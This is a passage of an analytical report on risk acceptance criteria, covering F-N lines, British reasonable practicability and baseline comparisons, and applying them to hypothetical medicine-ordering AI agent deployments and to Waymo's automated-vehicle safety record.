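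Another, more practical reply comes from Schaerlaekens, who thinks a shared standard is sometimes best because it makes decisions transparent, comparable and predictable, much as a speed limit applies equally to a racing driver and a poor driver. An outsider can check a curve against a published line without first agreeing on a value of u for every size of accident. This is a good reason to keep a line for hundreds of similar chemical sites, but a weaker one where companies can choose how to divide their activities into systems, since whether they meet the standard may then depend on how they divide them.

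### A thousand deaths together or apart

If u(n) = n, then 1,000 deaths in one accident are as bad as 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. Many people who work on disasters think the single accident is worse. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one death. Momal, in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, asked a panel of nuclear safety professionals, and their answers tended to confirm the aversion to large accidents that Farmer introduced early in the field's history. The Dutch flood study observes that a large accident can shock a nation, while many small ones can pass almost unnoticed. Britain's Health and Safety Commission, as quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, wanted decisions about the cost of precautions to reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

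The evidence about the wider public is less clear. O'Donnell summarises a literature review that found little sign that society is averse to multiple deaths as such. People react more strongly to an accident if they dread that kind of accident, if it suggests that more will follow, or if a company or government may be to blame. Ten deaths from such an accident could therefore alarm people more than a hundred from a familiar cause. A later report for the same project found some qualitative support for giving large accidents extra weight in decisions, but the balance of opinion was against including that weight in the numerical estimate of risk.

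A steep line also gives extreme weight to large accidents. Høj shows that the slope of the line acts like an exponent in the disutility function, so α = 2 corresponds to u(n) = n². An accident that kills 1,000 people then counts as much as a million separate deaths. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, that accident costs nearly 7 trillion francs beyond the deaths themselves. The faulty update in deployment C kills 20,000 people, so its total cost would be 2,800 trillion francs, at least 28 times the world's yearly output by Høj's figure. Few governments act as if they accept this weighting. Jongejan (2008) points out in *How safe is safe enough?* that the Netherlands itself uses a criterion averse to large accidents for industry, but counts deaths linearly in the cost-benefit analyses for its flood defences.

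Large accidents can do harm that separate deaths don't, such as overwhelming hospitals or frightening people away from a service that was protecting them. Høj recommends estimating these indirect consequences and adding them to the total. This is better than raising the number of deaths to a power, because the indirect harm depends on much more than the death toll. Separate deaths also give people time to respond. A developer might investigate the first few deaths in a year and prevent the rest, whereas a faulty update could kill 20,000 people before anyone traces the cause. But the estimate of expected deaths should already include that advantage, and counting it again in u would exaggerate it.

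A curved disutility function also brings back some of the inconsistency that Evans and Verlander wanted to remove. O'Donnell warns that measures that give extra weight to large accidents are open to "salami slicing". With u(n) = n², a company that persuaded a regulator to treat one accident with 20,000 deaths as ten accidents with 2,000 deaths each would reduce its total disutility tenfold, whereas with u(n) = n the total would stay the same.

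### The criteria applied to A, B and C

In deployment C, an accident that kills 20,000 people has a frequency of 10⁻³ a year, five times the British maximum for accidents that kill 50 or more. Deployments A and B meet that criterion because no single failure in either kills more than one person. The other criteria give different results.

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| British point: 50 or more deaths at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ times a year | Passes | Passes | 5 times the limit |
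| British point extended to a line, 0.01/n | 2,000 times the limit | 2,000 times the limit | 2,000 times the limit |
| Dutch line for one site, 10⁻³/n² | 20,000 times the limit | 20,000 times the limit | 400 million times the limit |
| Dutch national rule, E(N) + 3σ(N) | About 33 | About 33 | About 1,900 |

All three deployments exceed the extended British line by the same factor, 2,000. Each has fatal accidents of only one size, and for such a system a line with α = 1 limits F × n, the expected number of deaths per year. All three deployments have an expected 20 deaths a year, and the limit is 0.01. The line therefore can't distinguish A from C, and neither can an expected-cost budget.

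The verdict on A is also unreasonable because ministers approved the original figure for an industrial area and its neighbours. If a service with 10 million users were limited to 0.01 expected deaths a year, the average user's annual risk would be 1 in a billion, a thousandth of the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable.

The Dutch advisers on flood defences proposed a rule for the whole country, because many local risks that are tolerable separately can add up to a national risk that isn't. As TU Delft gives it, the rule is

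E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β.

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year, σ(N) is the standard deviation of the yearly number, and k is the weight given to that variation. The advisers proposed k = 3. The factor β comes from their limit on individual risk and is higher for risks that people choose and benefit from.

In A and B, people die almost independently of one another, so the standard deviation is about √20 ≈ 4.5 and the total is 20 + 3 × 4.5 ≈ 33. C is an all-or-nothing event with probability p = 0.001. When such an event kills either N people or nobody, the standard deviation is

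σ = N√(p(1 − p)) = 20,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 632,

and the total is 20 + 3 × 632 ≈ 1,916.

TU Delft's text gives the variance as p(1 − p)N, which is correct for N people who each die independently with probability p. Applied to C, this formula would wrongly give a standard deviation of about 4.5 and a total of 33, the same as for A, hiding the difference that the rule is meant to detect. The table in another version of the TU Delft textbook gives a standard deviation of 0.995 for an accident that kills 100 people with probability 0.0001, close to the 1.0 that the all-or-nothing formula gives.

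If using the agent is like driving a car, β = 1 and the limit is 100, so A and B pass and C fails. If it is like riding a motorcycle, the limit is 1,000 and C still fails. At β = 0.1, the value for flooding, the limit is 10 and all three fail. The rule separates A from C only when β is between about 0.33 and 19, so anyone applying it has to decide first how voluntary and beneficial the agent is. B always gets the same result as A because the rule doesn't account for who bears the risk.

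### What counts as the installation

A criterion for accidents applies to a defined unit, which for a chemical works is usually everything inside the fence. The Health and Safety Executive defines a "single major industrial activity" as one whose risk is assessed as a whole. Its examples include all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. This definition doesn't settle how to assess an AI agent, which has no location and may reach its users through many companies. Ziosi and colleagues make the related point that criteria in established industries assume a specific intended context.

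Suppose that 1,000 pharmacy businesses each provide the agent to 10,000 of deployment C's users. The faulty update would kill about 20 of each business's customers, or about 20,000 people in total. If regulators treated every business as a separate installation, all 1,000 would still meet the British criterion, since none would have an accident with 50 deaths.

The word "event" creates the same loophole. The 20,000 victims would die in different homes, perhaps over several days, and a developer could describe their deaths as 20,000 separate accidents. An explosion kills its victims in one place at one time, so regulators of chemical sites rarely have to ask whether the place, the time or the cause makes it a single event. For an agent, it makes sense to define an event by its cause, because place and time have little to do with whether one correction would have saved all the victims.

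The derivation of the Dutch line shows how much the unit matters. TU Delft obtains 10⁻³/n² from the national rule with β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites:

1. The national limit is 100 × 0.03 = 3.
2. If each site has a small yearly probability p of killing n people, its standard deviation is about n√p.
3. For 1,000 independent sites together, the standard deviation is √1,000 × n√p.
4. Leaving out the expected value, which is small by comparison, the rule becomes 3 × √1,000 × n√p ≤ 3, so p ≤ 10⁻³/n².

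The third step holds only if the sites fail independently. If one fault made all 1,000 fail together, the standard deviation would be 1,000 × n√p, and the limit for each site would have to be 10⁻⁶/n², a thousand times stricter. Businesses that run copies of one agent are closer to this case than to 1,000 separate filling stations.

Dutch flood analysts met the same problem with areas protected by separate dikes. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* estimates the national F-N curve by adding the curves for the separate areas, which treats floods in different areas as mutually exclusive. Suppose two areas each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a flood that kills 1,000 people. Adding their curves gives a 2 in 1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and no chance of more. If one storm always floods both, there is a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 2,000 deaths. The expected toll is two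 deaths a year either way. The study found that simultaneous floods significantly affect national societal risk.

These cases suggest applying the limit to everything one fault could affect, which for C means every user of the shared policy. Even that scope may be too narrow, since agents from several developers could rely on the same faulty medicines database. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses a much wider scope, defining risk tolerance as the total risk society will accept from AI systems. Somebody would then have to divide this total among developers, and the Dutch calculation shows that the fair share depends on whether their systems fail together.

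Slicing is also possible when the limit applies to each country. If C's users were spread evenly over 100 countries, each country would expect 0.2 deaths a year with a standard deviation of 6.3, so the expected deaths plus three standard deviations would come to about 19. The agent would meet the national rule at β = 1 in every country, although the developer's worldwide total would still be 1,916.

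A wider boundary also needs a new numerical limit. Schaerlaekens criticises analysts who applied the Dutch line for industrial sites to Schiphol, the national airport, and were surprised when the government held that different criteria should apply. Flemish practitioners made a similar mistake when they applied a criterion for large chemical sites to filling stations and wind turbines. Larger activities carry more societal risk and often bring more benefit, so exceeding a line meant for something smaller doesn't prove them unacceptable. Jongejan rejects uniform societal criteria altogether. On this view, limits on individual risk should provide equal treatment, and limits on societal risk should vary with the cost of making each activity safer.

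## Reasonable practicability

British employers have a duty that already varies with the cost of making an activity safer. They must keep reducing risk until any further measure would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Lawyers call this standard reasonable practicability. Statutes use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), while engineers usually say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE applies the same tests to both.

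### From a mine roof to a general duty

The leading case is Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 dispute about a rock fall in a coal mine. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

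Lord Justice Asquith, in the Court of Appeal, held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The defence succeeded only if the two were grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

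The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies the standard to employers in general. Section 2 requires them to protect their employees so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 3 extends the same duty to anyone else whom the business may expose to risk. Section 40 puts the burden of proof on the accused, who must show that doing more was not reasonably practicable. An employer that never considered further precautions will find this hard to prove.

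The European Commission thought the British wording too weak and took the United Kingdom to court in 2005. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure safety "in every aspect related to the work" and did not mention practicability. Its preamble added that safety should not be subordinate to purely economic considerations. The European Court of Justice dismissed the claim in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), holding that the directive did not require employers to be liable without fault. The Commission had accepted that employers need not eliminate every risk, and it had not shown how the British clause infringed their remaining duty to ensure safety.

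HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) presented the ruling as an endorsement, but the Court decided only that the Commission had not proved its case. McDonald warns in *Being reasonable* that the Court's adviser supported the dismissal but took a narrower view of what the clause may excuse. European trade unions feared that the ruling let financial considerations limit an employer's duty, according to ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007). HSE also pointed out that Britain had 1.1 workplace deaths per 100,000 workers in 2003, compared with an EU average of 2.5. That suggests the wording is compatible with a good safety record, but it doesn't show that the wording produced one, because countries differ in too many other ways.

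### The test, step by step

HSE's guidance amounts to the following procedure for an employer whose risks are tolerable but not negligible:

1. Put relevant good practice in place. This is the minimum, and an employer can't use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid it without showing that an alternative is at least as effective.
2. List the further measures that could reduce the risk.
3. For each measure, estimate the risk it would remove and the money, time and trouble it would take, starting from the present situation.
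4. Reject a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.
5. Adopt whichever of the remaining measures, alone or combined, leave the lowest risk, and repeat the review as technology and knowledge change.

HSE condensed the middle steps into two questions for operators of chemical sites: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

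HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* lets an employer count installation, training, maintenance and lost production as costs of a safety measure, but the employer must subtract any savings the measure brings. The employer's ability to pay is irrelevant, because HSE wants to hold rich and poor companies to the same standard. The employer also may not choose a less safe option just because it is much cheaper.

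For an agent that orders medicines, an obvious further measure is to ask the user before each order. The developer might object that the product's purpose is to act without asking. HSE's guidance sometimes allows this argument, since an inspector can't reject a design if the essence of the business depends on it. But HSE expects such cases to be rare, because most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways. An agent that asked only before ordering medicines could still do everything else on its own.

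### What the developer of A must spend

British officials use a value of preventing a fatality to compare money with deaths. HSE's figure covers human costs, lost output and medical costs. Its checklist gives £1,336,800 at 2003 prices, doubled for cancer, and its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites gives about £1.65 million for 2008. Officials raise the value as incomes grow, and the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* lists the values used in transport appraisal. The calculations below use the 2008 figure, and today's higher value would increase the results in proportion. For example, a value of £2.5 million would increase them by about half.

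Suppose the developer of deployment A could add a second check that halves the expected deaths from 20 to 10 a year. Preventing 10 deaths is worth 10 × £1.65 million = £16.5 million a year. The developer must adopt the check unless its cost exceeds this benefit multiplied by a disproportion factor:

largest required spending = factor × deaths prevented × value of preventing a fatality.

| Disproportion factor | Most the developer must spend a year | Per user | Where HSE's guidance uses the factor |
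|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £16.5 million | £1.65 | Minimum for risks close to broadly acceptable |
| 2 | £33 million | £3.30 | Low risks to the public |
| 3 | £49.5 million | £4.95 | Upper figure for risks to workers |
| 10 | £165 million | £16.50 | High risks to the public |

The factors of 2, 3 and 10 are rules of thumb that HSE took from its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of hazardous sites, sets the factor at 1 or possibly 2 for risks that are close to broadly acceptable and raises it to at least 10 at the upper limit of tolerability. Between those points, inspectors use their judgement. Above the limit, the employer must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, and a cost-benefit analysis can't justify leaving it as it is.

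Deployment A is only just above the broadly acceptable boundary, so a factor of about 2 seems right. The developer would then have to pay up to £33 million a year for the check. The developer should hesitate to reject a check that costs somewhat more, because HSE warns that the estimates behind such analyses can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the estimates here were wrong by a factor of three, a cost below about £99 million a year wouldn't be compelling evidence of gross disproportion. The developer also has to spread one-off costs over the life of the measure.

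People might want to spend more to prevent a death caused by an AI agent than one caused by a car. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) studied other hazards for HSE. In one part of the research, 78 people chose between small increases in their risk of dying in different ways. They dreaded murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning, but the low existing risk from such causes offset the dread, so the paper recommended using the same value for preventing a death from any of the hazards in that study.

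The researchers also asked people what society should prioritise, and blame affected their answers. People favoured preventing rail deaths over preventing the deaths of drivers who were at fault. Once the researchers adjusted for blame, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a car death. The users who die in A are probably not at fault, so the standard value might be somewhat low for them, but there is no strong case for a special value for AI.

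### The same benefit in B and C

Halving the expected deaths is worth £16.5 million a year in each of the three deployments, but the duty doesn't apply to them in the same way. Deployment B's vulnerable users face a risk above the upper limit, so the developer can't justify that risk by comparing costs and benefits.

B also shows why it matters which users a measure covers. Suppose a pharmacist could check a user's orders for £50 a year, halving that user's risk. In A, the developer would have to pay £500 million to cover all 10 million users. This is 30 times the benefit, so the developer could reject the measure. In B, checking only the 10,000 vulnerable users would cost £500,000, about 3% of the benefit. HSE expects employers to look for this kind of targeted measure when a general one is too expensive, although it writes about locations instead of users. The check would not be enough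 on its own, since the vulnerable users would still have a 1 in 1,000 risk.

In C, the developer might halve the chance of a faulty update by testing each update for longer. Because the accident would be so large, HSE has reason to use a factor of at least 10. With a factor of 10, it would require the developer to spend up to £165 million a year on the extra testing, and a higher factor would raise that amount. Halving the chance would still leave it at 1 in 2,000 a year, above the British limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

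### A duty that a low average does not discharge

A learner satisfies an expected-cost constraint by meeting the budget, but under the British duty a developer who meets a numerical limit must still reduce risk further where reasonably practicable. Suppose A's developer sets the budget at 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per task, twice the actual average. Training could then make the agent faster or more useful by letting expected deaths rise from 20 a year to 40. Under the British duty, the developer would have to consider the second check even at 20 deaths a year. HSE's note for inspectors also says that relaxing existing controls should be exceptional, for instance when new evidence shows that a substance is much less toxic than previously thought.

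In the Lagrangian method, the weight given to harm, λ, can fall to zero when average harm is below the budget. By contrast, reasonable practicability with a factor of 2 means the developer must be willing to pay up to £3.3 million for each expected death prevented, even when the risk is well within the tolerable region.

A developer could imitate part of this by setting a minimum for λ, provided it could express both reward and harm in money. That minimum would affect only what the model learns in training. The developer would have to look separately for measures outside training, such as the pharmacist's check and the longer testing of updates.

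### Applying the duty to AI

HSE holds that existing law already covers AI at work. In a December 2025 statement, it says that employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety in the workplace and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, including the risk from cyberattacks. The law sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies whatever the technology. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the rules apply to AI.

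A warehouse that uses an agent to direct its forklifts is clearly within this remit. A consumer's medicine agent is a harder case. Section 3 of the 1974 Act protects people a company doesn't employ, which seems broad enough to include the agent's users, but HSE describes its role mainly in terms of workplaces and their equipment. The duty concerns health, safety and welfare, so it wouldn't cover an agent that only loses people's money.

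*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes bringing the British approach to frontier AI. It focuses on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The paper criticises existing safety cases for AI, most of which argue that a finished model is safe to release because testing found nothing wrong. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, of which testing is only one part.

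In their approach, a developer first tries to eliminate a hazard, then makes it less likely or less severe, and finally records the remaining risk. Their example is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data is too large for the developer to remove all this information, so it trains the model on human feedback. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds another kind of safety training. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it further. This approach suits the second step of the British test well, since a developer that starts looking for precautions only after training will have missed many of the cheapest ones.

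Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which GovAI quotes, instead requires that the remaining risk from a high-risk AI system "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. It also requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, a separate provision calls for measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks.

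"Technically feasible" is closer to the "physically possible" that Asquith contrasted with the British standard. If a £1 billion measure would halve the deaths in A, its cost would be about 60 times the benefit. The British standard would let a developer reject it, but a literal reading of "technically feasible" would require it. "Acceptable" could be much weaker. Taken alone, it might let a developer stop once the risk met a chosen threshold, even if a cheap precaution remained. The British test is easier to apply here because it relates each precaution to its cost.

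### Difficulties with the test

Critics can fairly complain that nobody has defined "gross", even though the duty carries criminal penalties. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account, and it has no formula of its own. This leaves a lot of uncertainty about the required spending, which in A changes by nearly £150 million a year when the factor moves from 1 to 10.

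Still, many cases are easy to decide. Whatever the factor, the developer must adopt a measure that costs less than its benefit and can reject one that costs 100 times its benefit. The estimate of risk is also often less certain than the factor. HSE says that estimates of how often accidents will happen at chemical plants can be wrong by ten times or more, and engineers understand chemical plants much better than they understand AI agents. A regulator for AI could make the factor more certain by publishing its own rules of thumb, but the estimate of risk would still be uncertain.

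The test is also hard to apply in a new field because it starts from good practice, and a new field has very little. In most industries, companies can derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards, but Feakins and colleagues say this is not yet possible for frontier AI. The government explained in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* that even suppliers of ordinary work equipment have to develop their own tests to show that a product is safe.

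Without good practice to follow, the duty takes more work to meet but is no weaker. According to HSE, an employer that follows good practice does not have to weigh risks and costs explicitly. An employer with none to follow has to do that weighing itself. Developers can't just point to what everyone else does, because HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough.

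The test is least convincing for possible catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the severity really is infinite, any reduction in the probability has infinite value, so no cost could be disproportionate to it and the developer could never stop reducing the risk.

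Using a finite number doesn't help much. At £1.65 million each, the deaths of 8 billion people come to about £13 quadrillion. A measure that lowered the probability by 1 in a million would be worth £13 billion, and one that lowered it by 1 in a billion would be worth £13 million. Nobody can tell those two reductions apart for an event that has never happened, so the developer could justify almost any decision.

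For ordinary disasters, the same arithmetic can require little spending. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Preventing the explosion is worth £9,283 over that time, so even with a factor of 10 the company might have to spend only about £93,000.

HSE's guidance does not base such decisions on arithmetic alone. When the uncertainty is large or the worst case would kill many people, inspectors expect employers to adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight. If there is good reason to think serious harm might occur, and the science is too uncertain to rule a measure out, HSE applies the precautionary principle. This approach is sensible, but it works best for affordable measures and doesn't settle whether a developer should give up a very valuable system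 to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. A separate upper limit on the probability of catastrophe would address that decision more directly, although somebody would still have to estimate the probability.

Finally, a developer might argue that competitors' lower standards limit what is practicable, because customers may leave if the second check makes its agent slower. The simple version of this argument fails under British law, because the assessment excludes a company's finances and a project's viability.

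A better version concerns the users themselves. Suppose the check drives 3 million of A's 10 million users to a rival whose agent is twice as dangerous as A was before the check. The remaining 7 million users can expect 7 deaths a year, and the 3 million who left can expect 12. The total is 19, so the check prevents one death a year instead of the 10 it would prevent if no one left. With a factor of 2, the most the developer would have to spend falls from £33 million to £3.3 million.

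HSE subtracts the risk that a measure transfers to other people, but only to the extent that the employer controls that risk, according to its note for inspectors. A developer doesn't control its rival's agent, so it probably couldn't subtract the risk from people switching to that agent. This limit is reasonable, because without it every developer could excuse its own standards by pointing to someone else's. Within one country, a regulator can also hold the rival to the same duty, which removes much of the incentive to switch. It has no such power over a rival abroad, so switching could then cause extra deaths that the legal test leaves out.

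## Being no worse than a baseline

A developer whose users would otherwise turn to a more dangerous rival may want regulators to compare the two agents instead of holding either to a fixed limit. A relative criterion does this. It allows a system if its risk is no higher than that of a baseline, which is usually whatever the system replaces or joins:

R_new ≤ R_baseline.

R can be any measure of risk, such as expected deaths, the risk to the most exposed person or the frequency of large accidents. Dominance over a reference policy applies the same idea to the whole distribution of cost. Using this criterion avoids having to decide how many deaths are tolerable, but it means treating the baseline's level of risk as acceptable. A service that kills 1,900 people a year would pass if it replaced one that killed 2,000.

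### Automated vehicles against human drivers

Automated vehicles are the closest precedent for a shared agent, because one learned policy drives every car in a fleet. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas.

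Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) provided an outside check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the institute kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars.

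| Source and driverless miles | Outcome | Human baseline | Reduction per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 56.7 million | Serious injury or death | Drivers in the same areas | 85% |
| IIHS, about 50 million, 2021–2024 | Any crash worth reporting to police | Drivers in the same four cities | 68% |
| IIHS, same miles | Any injury | Same | 81% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Any injury | Drivers in the same areas, without freeways | 82% |
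| Waymo, same miles | Serious injury or death | Same | 95% |

These differences are large, but the three studies aren't independent, because most of the miles in the two smaller ones also count towards Waymo's total. The institute also found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes varied widely between cities. It was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

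Nobody can yet make the same comparison for deaths alone. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites an American average of about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause fewer than four deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

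The comparison also depends on which baseline is chosen. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where it operates, but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the human rate there and 66% below the human rate in Phoenix. Koopman and Widen add that the average human driver has an older car with fewer safety features. Automatic emergency braking could account for a new automated vehicle's whole advantage, even if its computer drove worse than a person would in the same car.

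### Positive risk balance and the British standard

Engineers use the term "positive risk balance" for the requirement that an automated vehicle be no more dangerous than a human driver. Koopman and Widen trace it to a German ethics commission, which in 2017 opposed licensing automated systems unless they were expected to produce "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The argument for the requirement is that fewer people will die if every mile automated cars take over from human drivers becomes less dangerous and people travel no further than before.

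Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without them. Ministers can't authorise vehicles under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

The two requirements can give different results. Suppose automated taxis took over all car travel and crashed 20% less often per mile, but were so convenient that people travelled 30% further. The number of crashes would rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04.

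The Department for Transport published draft principles in *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026). It considers "careful and competent" a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo's published crash rates compare its cars with all local drivers, so they don't test this standard. A comparison with sober and attentive drivers would require figures for how many miles such people drive, and those figures don't exist.

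The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, partly for lack of data. It proposes to judge how a vehicle behaves, for example whether it anticipates hazards and obeys traffic law. Under one principle, developers should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which a comparison of averages would not require.

### What a lower crash rate can conceal

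Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, accepts positive risk balance as a minimum but denies that it is enough. His main thought experiment in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* is deliberately extreme. Automated cars replace every human driver in the United States, and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But each of the 10,000 victims is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman doubts that the public would accept this, even though 30,000 fewer people would die each year.

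Waymo's figures don't show this pattern for the groups it reports. Crashes that injure pedestrians are 93% less frequent than with human drivers, and crashes that injure cyclists are 86% less frequent. A smaller group could still be worse off and barely affect these figures, just as deployment B's vulnerable users barely affect an average over 10 million people.

Koopman and Widen also object that the law doesn't let good conduct excuse bad conduct. Someone who has saved 1,000 lives may not kill one person, and a driver with a perfect 40-year record who runs a red light while drunk is still guilty. Koopman and Widen want computer drivers held to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible.

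Waymo's self-driving cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, which would get a human driver into trouble. American drivers must stop for a bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the American vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo's cars received 12 citations in under two months for failing to stay stopped. The software prioritized getting out of other vehicles' way. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road.

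Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025 and said it believed that they now handled school buses better than human drivers do. The district then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents came after the update. The problem therefore persisted, though the update may have reduced it, because the period after the update was much longer.

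The third objection is that cars in a fleet can all have the same fault. Koopman and Widen point out that a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic signals could affect hundreds of cars at once, which would undermine any forecast that treats crashes as independent. Waymo's freeway driving shows how a fault can recur. The company restricted freeway trips, recalled its cars over their behaviour around construction zones and began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after three of them separately drove into closed construction zones. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the state as calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Within days, Waymo issued new recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo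 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Neither problem would have shown up in Waymo's crash comparison. The company reported no collisions from passing school buses or from entering closed lanes, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

### The cost of waiting

The main reply is that delaying a safer system also kills people. Koopman and Widen describe an argument by Kalra and Groves (2017) for deploying automated vehicles as soon as they are 10% safer than human drivers. If such vehicles did all the driving in the United States, they would prevent about 4,000 of 40,000 road deaths a year. If they did 1% of the driving, they would prevent about 40. The Department for Transport similarly warns that a standard above "careful and competent" would delay the benefits.

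In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue that under certain plausible conditions, driving an ordinary car would become comparable to driving drunk, and a ban on selling new ordinary cars would be justified. The comparison is strongest if automated cars are safer for other people as well as for their passengers, so Koopman's worry about shifting risk onto pedestrians applies here too.

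A much bolder version of the argument is that extra deaths now are acceptable if they help perfect the technology sooner. Positive risk balance rightly rules this out, because people would certainly die for a benefit that may never arrive.

The disagreement over a system that is already safer is narrower than it seems. Koopman agrees that once a vehicle is safer than the human baseline, nobody should hold it back to wait for further improvement on that measure. But he treats the other requirements as constraints, so a vehicle that violates any of them is unacceptable however many lives it saves. In his own thought experiment, banning the cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year but bring back 40,000, which is very hard to defend if the only options are to ban the cars or allow them.

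The developer could make the cars slow down near schools, or avoid them, while it fixed the fault. California's order also left Waymo free to continue on ordinary streets. Koopman's examples therefore support a duty to find and repair dangerous patterns, and liability for each negligent crash, more than they support keeping a safer system off the road.

The public may demand more safety than either side does. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and others (2018) suggesting that people would tolerate automated vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about 6 times lower than the human rate, and its rate of serious-injury crashes is about 19 times lower. Waiting for a hundredfold improvement would give up most of the benefit in order to reassure the public.

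### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Developers of frontier AI make a similar comparison when they assess the marginal risk of misuse, which is the risk a model adds beyond a chosen baseline. This is sensible because if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits.

Developers don't all use the same baseline for what is already available. One may compare its model with textbooks and search engines, another with the models that rivals already offer. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack is 1.0% without AI, 1.4% with existing models and 1.5% once a new model is available. The new model adds 0.5 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 0.1 compared with existing models. If the limit is an increase of 0.2 points, the model fails the first test and passes the second. The estimates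 are also weak. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools people give them.

When the baseline includes rivals' models, a risk that several companies create together can be attributed to none of them. If five companies offer models that are equally useful to an attacker, withdrawing any one of them would change nothing, so each model's marginal risk is zero. Yet the five together may be responsible for the entire increase in risk over a world without them.

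Comparing each release with the last one causes a different problem. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk of its predecessor, and every release uses the full allowance. After n releases, the risk is

R_n = R_0 × 1.05ⁿ.

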